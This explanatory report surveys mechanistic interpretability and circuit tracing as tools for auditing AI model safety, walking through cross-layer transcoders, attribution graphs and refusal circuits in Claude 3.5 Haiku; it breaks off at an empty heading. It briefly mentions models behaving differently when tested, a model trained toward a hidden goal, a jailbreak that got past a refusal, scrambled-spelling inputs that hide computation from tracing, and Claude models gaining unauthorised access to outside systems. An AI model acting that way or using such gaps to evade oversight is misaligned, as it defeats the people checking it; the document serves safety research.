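# Mechanistic interpretability and circuit tracing as tools for checking the safety of AI models, in training and after deployment

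## What do these methods look at, and when in a model's life can they be used?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network and how they relate to what the network does. Researchers try to work out which internal quantities represent which concepts, and how the network combines them to produce an output. Circuit tracing is the branch that maps this process for a single output. Much of the work is motivated by safety, because people want to know why a model behaves well before they rely on it to keep doing so.

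The usual way to check a model is behavioural testing, which means giving it inputs and grading the outputs. This takes little time or money, but a good score doesn't show why the model did well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the University of Oxford, points out that two models with identical outputs may run very different computations, one of them a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also have learned to recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. Behavioural testing needs only *black-box* access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Interpretability needs *white-box* access, which includes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input).

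### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks, and produces one new token at a time. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and a final step turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher score is more likely to come next.

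Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far and brings in a weighted mix of information from their vectors. In a sentence that begins "The parents of the boy", attention can carry the fact that the subject is plural to the position where the verb will come. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries in the longer list are the neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 of them in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

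Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. If r is the residual stream at one token, a the attention output, m the MLP output and i the number of the layer, then

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r₀ is the token's starting vector. At any depth, the stream is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have written. A researcher can split it back into those contributions, and as Barez and colleagues explain, this additive structure is a large part of what makes transformers open to mechanistic analysis.

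### Why single neurons are hard to read

An obvious way to start is to find out what each neuron responds to. This often works in image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dogs' heads in any pose. But it also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this, with several meanings, are called *polysemantic*, and they make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately. Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

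The leading explanation is *superposition*. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, but most concepts are absent from most inputs, so they can share neurons with little interference because they seldom appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

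Features interfere with each other when a model stores more of them than it has dimensions. If five features are arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions, a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. It registers at about −0.81 along the two far directions, but the network's nonlinear function removes this by setting negative values to zero. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large model has room for a great many features with little interference.

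How far this explains neurons in real models is less settled. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Barez and colleagues cite later work in which polysemantic neurons appear even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have one. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

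### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

If concepts do not line up with neurons, researchers usually study *features* instead. A feature is a direction in the activations, or sometimes a single neuron, that responds to a recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature to predict the concept and also to matter causally, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes the related behaviour. Many candidate features in the literature have met only the first requirement.

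The most common tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, far more of them than the activation has entries, and rewrites each activation x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset and each f is the strength of one feature. Training penalises the gap between x and the sum. It typically also penalises the total size of the strengths, which pushes almost all of them to zero on any given input and leaves only a few features active. The autoencoder learns the features without a preset list of concepts, and researchers name them afterwards, mostly by reading the passages of text on which each one is most active.

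Rewriting a model's activations as dictionary features loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature dictionary. The model then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Later work has also weakened part of the case for dictionaries. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, matches verbs to subjects. They found that roughly a hundred neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and that circuits built from neurons were as compact as those built from autoencoder features. Earlier attempts had trouble partly because researchers built circuits from the MLP's output, where the second matrix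 has already mixed the neurons together. Those circuits were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons themselves.

Researchers can draw a model's whole computation as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A *circuit* is a small part of that graph whose parts together carry out a behaviour. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a skill, such as comparing two numbers, across a whole dataset. Circuit tracing in its current form is narrower, since it follows how features combined to produce one output from one prompt.

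### Two questions about one prompt

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and scores them for one property. To build one, a researcher gathers inputs with and without the property, records the activations, and fits a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Often this is logistic regression:

score = σ(w·x + b)

The vector w is the direction that best separates the groups, b is an offset, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A probe therefore requires a concept chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained on activations without one, and its features are named afterward.

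An *intervention* changes an internal value while the model runs, to see what the value causes. In a simple example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "the capital of Italy is", saves one activation, and pastes it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The swap does not show what the prompts have in common, such as the answer being a city. Other interventions delete a value or amplify it.

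An example shows why probes and circuits are different kinds of evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. The model might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training.

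Suppose someone trained a probe for Texas and ran it on this prompt. A high score would show that the activations contain information about Texas, but the score could be just as high if the model had memorised the answer and never used that information. The probe shows whether a concept is present, but not how the model got from the input to the output. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes probes as useful clues that are not mechanistic explanations by themselves.

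Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's route to the answer with an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on this prompt. They found a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer Austin. The graph also showed a shortcut path, so both guesses were partly right. Because the graph describes a more readable stand-in for the model, the team also intervened on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

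That last result is hard to explain unless the model was using Texas as an intermediate step. Arora and colleagues later found a comparable circuit in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, so the finding does not depend on one company's model or one kind of feature. The Texas example is a favourable case, though, as Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

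The methods behind this example took about five years to develop. Olah and colleagues set out the circuits programme for image models in March 2020, and Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) extended it to small transformers. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists the next steps: the superposition experiments in September 2022, a sparse autoencoder for a one-layer transformer in October 2023, and one for Claude 3 Sonnet, a full commercial model, in May 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presented the method for drawing attribution graphs, which relies on a trained substitute for the MLP layers called a cross-layer transcoder. The Claude 3.5 Haiku study appeared the same day. Probing developed separately in language research, where it flourished between 2016 and 2019.

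### Four points of use

Developers, auditors and investigators can use these tools during training, in an audit before release, live in deployment, or in an investigation after something has gone wrong. The time they have and their access to the model's weights differ considerably between these stages.

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the weights along the way, so there is time to study how a feature or a behaviour develops. Only the developer has these copies, except in a few open research projects that publish them. Because the weights keep changing during training, a dictionary of features fitted to one copy may need refitting for the next. Arora and colleagues give this as a reason to work with neurons directly.

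Before release, the developer's own staff have full access to the model and as much time as the launch date allows. Outsiders have much less of both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of leading AI companies as of January 2026 and found that assessors rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Aviation certification, by comparison, takes months. The paper also describes a middle level of access, *gray-box*, in which an assessor sees some of the internals, such as the model's written reasoning or part of its activations. But many assessors had only black-box access, and they rarely if ever received model internals. Without them, an auditor cannot train a probe on the model, let alone trace a circuit. Models with openly published weights are the exception, because anyone with enough hardware can examine them.

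An audit also describes the model only as it was at the time of the audit. Developers adjust models and the software around them after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

Checks in live deployment have far less time. A runtime check, one that applies automatically to each request or action, must finish within a fraction of a second because a user or another program is waiting, and its computation is repeated for every request. Whoever runs the model has the weights, whether that is the developer, a cloud company hosting the model under contract, or anyone if the weights are public. A business that sends requests to someone else's model has black-box access and can check only the text. Probes suit runtime checks because the model has already computed the activations and a linear score adds very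 little arithmetic, and some developers run them on live traffic. Circuit tracing, by contrast, requires drawing a graph for a single output, which a person usually then has to interpret.

After an incident, investigators can spend days or months on a handful of transcripts, and they know which outputs need explaining. Anthropic, for example, has published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Investigators need the exact version of the model that was running and a record of what it received. For a closed model, the developer usually holds both, so outsiders depend on its cooperation. Circuit tracing is better suited to this work than to live use because it explains one output at a time. Even so, Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain the choice of a single token, while an incident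 involving an AI agent may involve many thousands.

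## How does circuit tracing work, step by step?

To trace how a model arrived at an output, researchers need interpretable units and a way to measure how much one unit influences another. MLP layers make both difficult because their neurons are often polysemantic and their nonlinear functions make the effect of one input depend on the others. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layers that is easier to interpret, and built their graphs from this substitute. A graph is thus only a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it on that model.

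### Training a cross-layer transcoder

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates the computation of an MLP. It predicts the MLP's output from its input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used transcoders to turn a model's computation on one input into a graph of linear steps. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

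Let xₗ be the vector that the MLP at layer l receives at some token. The strengths of the features at that layer are

fₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

Eₗ is the encoder, a matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying it by xₗ gives a number for each feature, which measures how far xₗ points in that feature's direction. JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

The transcoder then reconstructs the MLP's output at layer l from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

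m̂ₗ = D₁ₗf₁ + D₂ₗf₂ + … + Dₗₗfₗ

The D matrices are decoders. D₂ₗ, for example, holds the vectors that layer-2 features add to the output at layer l. In a 20-layer model, a layer-2 feature has 19 such vectors, one for each layer from 2 to 20.

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimise

Σₗ ‖m̂ₗ − mₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · fᵢ)

The first sum is the squared gap between the reconstruction and the real MLP output mₗ, added up over the layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, which covers every feature in every layer. The vector dᵢ is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and the researchers choose the constants λ and c. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strong they are. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking all the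 strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. On an average token, 88 features were active in the research model's transcoder and 235 in Haiku's. The reconstruction error, as a share of the size of the real outputs, was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. The team estimated that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Researchers can then reuse the same transcoder for any number of prompts.

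Cross-layer transcoders let features write to many layers because models often strengthen the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. On a capital-analogy prompt, it cut the average input-to-output path from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

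A shorter graph is easier to read, but it can misrepresent how the model works. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other, but the cross-layer graph showed none of this. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a computation with several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results, which the sparsity penalty can reward. The post's evidence from real language models is preliminary, but it is directly relevant to examples like the Dallas prompt, where researchers want to know how many steps the model takes.

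### From transcoder to replacement model

The *replacement model* is the original model with each MLP output swapped for the transcoder's reconstruction. The attention layers stay the same. Researchers can run the replacement model and compare its predictions with the original's. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model produced the same most likely next token on about 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases. The test is also demanding because a small error in an early layer changes the input to all the later ones.

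A substitute that disagrees with the model half the time cannot explain a particular output. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*, which borrows three things from the original model's run on that prompt:

- **Error terms.** At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction, as a fixed vector.
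- **Attention patterns.** The attention part of a layer consists of several *attention heads*, which work in parallel, each with its own weights. The local model uses the weights from the original run.
- **Normalisation factors.** Models rescale the residual stream before each part reads it, dividing by a number that depends on the stream's size. The local model keeps these numbers fixed too.

With these additions, the local model's activations and output exactly match the original's. Because the additions guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere.

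They also reported that transcoders clearly outperformed the model's own neurons as building blocks, but later work has overturned part of that result. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a single matrix per layer to correct the output. The corrected neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but they kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. This pattern also appeared in other models, and it suggests that some of what a transcoder learns improves the reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. Their measure compares the full set of next-token probabilities, so it can't be compared directly with the 50% figure.

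Many transcoder features are also near-copies of single neurons. Across 13 open transcoders, such copies made up roughly half of the active features in late layers. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start, the copies accounted for about half or more of the features that reappeared. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 of a dictionary's million features recurred, close to the 20,480 units they counted by treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

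Transcoders kept an advantage on very specific concepts. For common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Most of these results concern per-layer transcoders, but in two small open cross-layer transcoders, the features that relied most on writing to later layers were the least like any neuron. This is a further hint that the cross-layer connections may not reflect the original model.

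### Computing the edges

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each token, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another. If s is the source feature, t the target feature and fₛ the source's strength on this prompt, then

A(s→t) = fₛ · w(s→t)

The weight w is fixed for the prompt because the transcoder has replaced the MLP's nonlinear step and the local model has frozen the attention patterns and normalisation factors. Only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain between one feature's output and the next feature's input. Doubling the source feature's strength therefore doubles its contribution to that input, however active the other features are.

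The weight itself is

w(s→t) = Σₗ eₜ · (Jₗdₛₗ)

Here dₛₗ is the vector that the source writes at layer l, and eₜ is the target's row of the encoder. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. The matrix Jₗ maps a vector at the source's token and layer l to its contribution to the target's input, summed over every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

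Suppose, with made-up numbers and a residual stream of only two dimensions, that a Dallas feature in layer 1 has strength 2. It writes the vector (0.6, 0.2) at layer 1 and (0.3, 0.1) at layer 2. An attention head in layer 3 copies the stream from the Dallas token to the last token with a frozen weight of 0.5, so the vectors arrive as (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). A Texas feature in layer 3 at the last token has the encoder row (1, −1). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the first vector and 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1 for the second. The weight is 0.3, and the edge is

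A = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6

The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied. If the Texas feature receives 0.6 from the Dallas feature, 0.7 from other features, −0.3 from a feature that suppresses it and 0.2 from error terms, its total is 1.2. With a threshold of 1, it is active at strength 1.2. Without the Dallas feature, the total would be 0.6 and the Texas feature would switch off. Removing an edge of 0.6 would therefore reduce the feature's activity by 1.2. The graph shows how much each input contributed on this prompt, so it doesn't always predict what would happen if a feature were missing.

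A program works backwards from each target and computes all of its incoming edges in one pass. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, researchers start from the output and follow only the most influential nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, limited its graphs to 7,500 features because larger ones fit poorly in memory. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used per-layer transcoders to show that the same calculation works for models that take images as well as text.

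### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the part that matters, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along all possible paths. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering its target, so that the edges into any node add up to 1. In the toy example, the absolute values of the edges into the Texas feature total 1.8, and the Dallas feature's share is 0.6 / 1.8, or one third. If the Texas feature's share of the edges into the output "Austin" is 0.3, the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin has a strength of 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1.

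If N is the matrix of these shares, N² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, N³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The program ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps those that together account for about 80% of it. It then prunes the edges in a similar way, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

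The threshold is a matter of judgement. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, keeping 80% left 55, and keeping 70% left 27. Ameisen and colleagues also compute a completeness score, the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from readable nodes in the graph, with error terms and pruned nodes counted as missing. At these three thresholds, the score was 0.87, 0.70 and 0.58.

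Researchers name the remaining features by reading the text that activates them and checking which output tokens they promote. Several features often play the same role. In the acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but all that mattered was that the word starts with D. The researchers combine such features into a *supernode*. They need to do this because transcoder features tend to be narrower than the concepts people have in mind. When the team tried twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

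For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues drew a diagram of a few groups of features. One branch is the path from Dallas to Texas. In the other, the word "capital" activates features for the concept of a capital, and these activate a group the researchers labelled "say a capital" because it promotes the names of capital cities as the next word. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of the token "Austin". The shortcut is an edge from Dallas to "say Austin" that doesn't pass through Texas. The diagram is heavily simplified, since the researchers chose the groups and left out many smaller contributions.

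### Testing the graph on the original model

The last step is to change features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. The researchers calculate what the MLP outputs would be with a feature weakened or strengthened, hold them at those values over a range of layers, and let the rest of the model run as usual. Setting a feature to zero often changes too little, so to suppress it they set it to a negative multiple of its original strength. They suspect zero is not enough because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

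The most informative result on the Dallas prompt was that suppressing the Dallas features had little effect on "say a capital", and suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. The graph predicts this if the two routes are separate until they meet at "say Austin". In the swap experiments, places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention than California did, so they may fit the circuit less naturally.

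Part of this agreement is automatic. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating B, and B activating C. With the attention patterns frozen, weakening A almost has to weaken B, because the test uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Effects further along the chain, such as a change in C, are better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

The predictions are roughly right but not exact. Ameisen and colleagues found two paths in a graph for the sum 36 + 59, one that estimated the size of the answer and one that computed its last digit. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, which has the correct first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

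Broader tests gave similar results. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The team also made the same small changes to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Over more layers the effects became less similar, especially in size. Claims about neighbouring steps in a graph are therefore safer than claims about long chains.

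### What the graphs leave out

Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. They show how much of the computation the features fail to capture, which is sometimes most of it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from. Unusual inputs, which attackers often use on purpose, are likely to cause this problem because the transcoder was trained on few like them.

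Freezing attention leaves a different gap in the graph, which shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head took it from that token. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traces this answer to the earlier word "Sally", which explains very little. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

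A graph also contains only active features. Sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature that would have prevented it stayed inactive. Finding that feature among millions of other inactive ones usually requires a guess or a comparison with a similar prompt.

### Tracing through attention

Anthropic's team partly filled the attention gap in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, started from the way a head chooses its tokens. For each pair of positions, the head computes a score from the residual stream at the position receiving information (the *query*) and at the position supplying it (the *key*):

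score = x_query · (W x_key)

W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. If sparse autoencoders rewrite both vectors as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

score ≈ Σᵢⱼ fᵢgⱼ (dᵢ · Wdⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query position, gⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key position, and the d vectors are their directions. The full expression also has terms for the offsets and reconstruction errors. Researchers rank the feature pairs by the size of their contributions to see which pairs led the head to attend to that token.

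Researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge. In a transcoder graph, two features may be many layers apart, and the number of routes through the heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by fitting a sparse autoencoder to the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. With this method, however, the steps through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and those edges may hold only for the exact prompt.

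In the Aunt Sally example, the new graphs showed features for "name of an aunt or uncle" at both positions. These features matched each other and led certain attention heads to attend to "Sally". When the team removed these features from the key side of those heads, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Moving these features to another option shifted the model's answer. The team still couldn't fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

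The extension also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads responded if the object and the colour matched, and others if they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads alone changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model did not seem to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question.

The method explains a head's score for one token at a time, but the attention pattern depends on how all the tokens' scores compare. Work on attention continues with *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interactive tool for studying how attention heads behave across many texts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, still states that researchers "lack tools to understand why a model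 attends to a particular token". It proposes splitting the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. The estimate that graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts predates all of this work.

### Open tools and larger graphs

Researchers outside Anthropic can now apply the method to open models. The software library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users change features to test them. It needs a trained transcoder, and several are public. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, announced cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and a Gemma model on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used a public set of per-layer transcoders, each with 163,840 features, for the Qwen-3 models.

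People who want to train their own transcoder can use *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library that covers the whole process. Storage is one obstacle, because a cross-layer transcoder needs activations from every layer at once. Jin and Harrasse report in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* that the library compresses stored activations to between a quarter and a twelfth of their size, with a 2–3% loss in reconstruction quality. It was used to train a transcoder with 1.5 million features for Llama 3.2 1B on eight GPUs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), from the same group, traces backwards from the concept that a probe detects instead of from an output token, which could show where the probe's signal comes from.

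These public cross-layer transcoders are for small models. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) proposes a method for larger ones, called hierarchical attribution graph decomposition. The method merges closely connected features into groups, then merges those into larger groups until the graph is small. A neural network then predicts which large groups belong to the circuit, and the method searches only inside those. Finally, it removes features one by one to check that the circuit needs them. According to the paper, the number of operations grows as n² log n for a graph with n nodes, compared with 2ⁿ for trying every possible circuit.

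Uddin and colleagues report that in Llama-70B, the largest model they tested, a circuit of 347 nodes and 8,923 edges kept 82% of the model's accuracy on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock). An older automated method ran out of memory on a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

These results warrant caution. The paper credits the hierarchy with the gain in speed, but in its own comparison the procedure was faster without the hierarchy, taking 0.3 times as long. Its "cross-layer transcoder" only predicts which features will be active in the next layer, unlike the one described above. It also leaves out attention heads, and 15–20% of the variation in activations remains unexplained. The comparison with 2ⁿ also doesn't suit an attribution graph, because the computation it needs is proportional to the number of active features. The method addresses a different problem,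 finding a small circuit for a whole task. Uddin and colleagues themselves doubt that people can make sense of a circuit with 347 nodes.

### Automating the reading

In 2025, researchers annotated graphs by hand, which was the slowest part of the work. Fully annotating one graph could take one to two hours, and Ameisen and colleagues had found no automatic way to group features that covered all their cases. Language models can now do much of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from example texts and sort the descriptions into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features. A final pass merged duplicates and dropped irrelevant groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with 585 features.

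The team tested the procedure on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, using transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. The procedure found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were present but the model missed them, and in the third they were not in the pruned graph. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the machine's groups scored at least about as well as the human ones in automated tests of how easy they were to interpret.

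Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences. A stronger model picked out ten as interesting, and the researchers agreed about two. In one of those two, features for rivers were active before the model being traced had written anything about water, and it went on to name a river.

This works less well on harder material. For arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found. The procedure also ignores the edges of the graph and relies on what each feature responds to, which can be misleading. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related words. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to red, but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature feeds features for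 colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

Information about what a feature feeds into can therefore improve its label. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten sets of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each set by how likely they were to change the model's answer. With example texts alone, it scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and 1 means it always came last. When the researchers added the output words each feature promotes and its main downstream connections, the score improved to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

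Other methods use more than the example texts. *ADAG* (2026) groups features by what influences them and what they influence, then generates a description of each group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. It then checks whether swapping a group's features changes the output more than swapping randomly chosen features. If it doesn't, the group's label has not identified anything specific.

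## What has circuit tracing shown about safety-relevant behaviour?

The most detailed findings concern Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to study how it refuses harmful requests, why it sometimes invents answers, and whether its written reasoning matches how it reached its answer. They also applied the method to a separate model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Work from 2026 covers open models and many more examples, though some of it uses a different kind of circuit.

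### Refusing harmful requests

Haiku refuses the request "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. The model will advertise either product alone, so the refusal depends on information about the combination. Because Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the word "I" to find what led to the refusal.

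The route is easier to follow when a blunter request asks how to make a bomb. Features for bombs and weapons combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activated features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with features that respond to any conversation between a person and an assistant, these activated a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which raised the score of "I".

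To see whether other refusals work similarly, the team drew graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features mattered consistently, and they fell into two kinds. Some respond to a particular danger, such as backdoors in computer security, and are active mostly in ordinary text. Others respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation, and receive input from the first kind.

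This suggests that the model acquired the behaviour in two stages. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, it may learn about many separate dangers. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns it into an assistant, may then connect those dangers to a general category of harmful requests. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features, which fits this account. It remains a hypothesis because the evidence comes from a finished model rather than copies saved during training.

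The refusal features also formed several loose groups, so Lindsey and colleagues think refusal is more complicated than a single linear yes-or-no test. However, *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), which examines how many tests a claim about a circuit requires, reports that 200 fresh tests were enough to certify that removing one direction in the activations eliminates a model's refusals. The two findings are compatible if many features contribute to refusal through a shared direction.

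Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case in which a prompt got past Haiku's refusal. In that case, strengthening a feature for the dangerous request activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately.

### Invented answers

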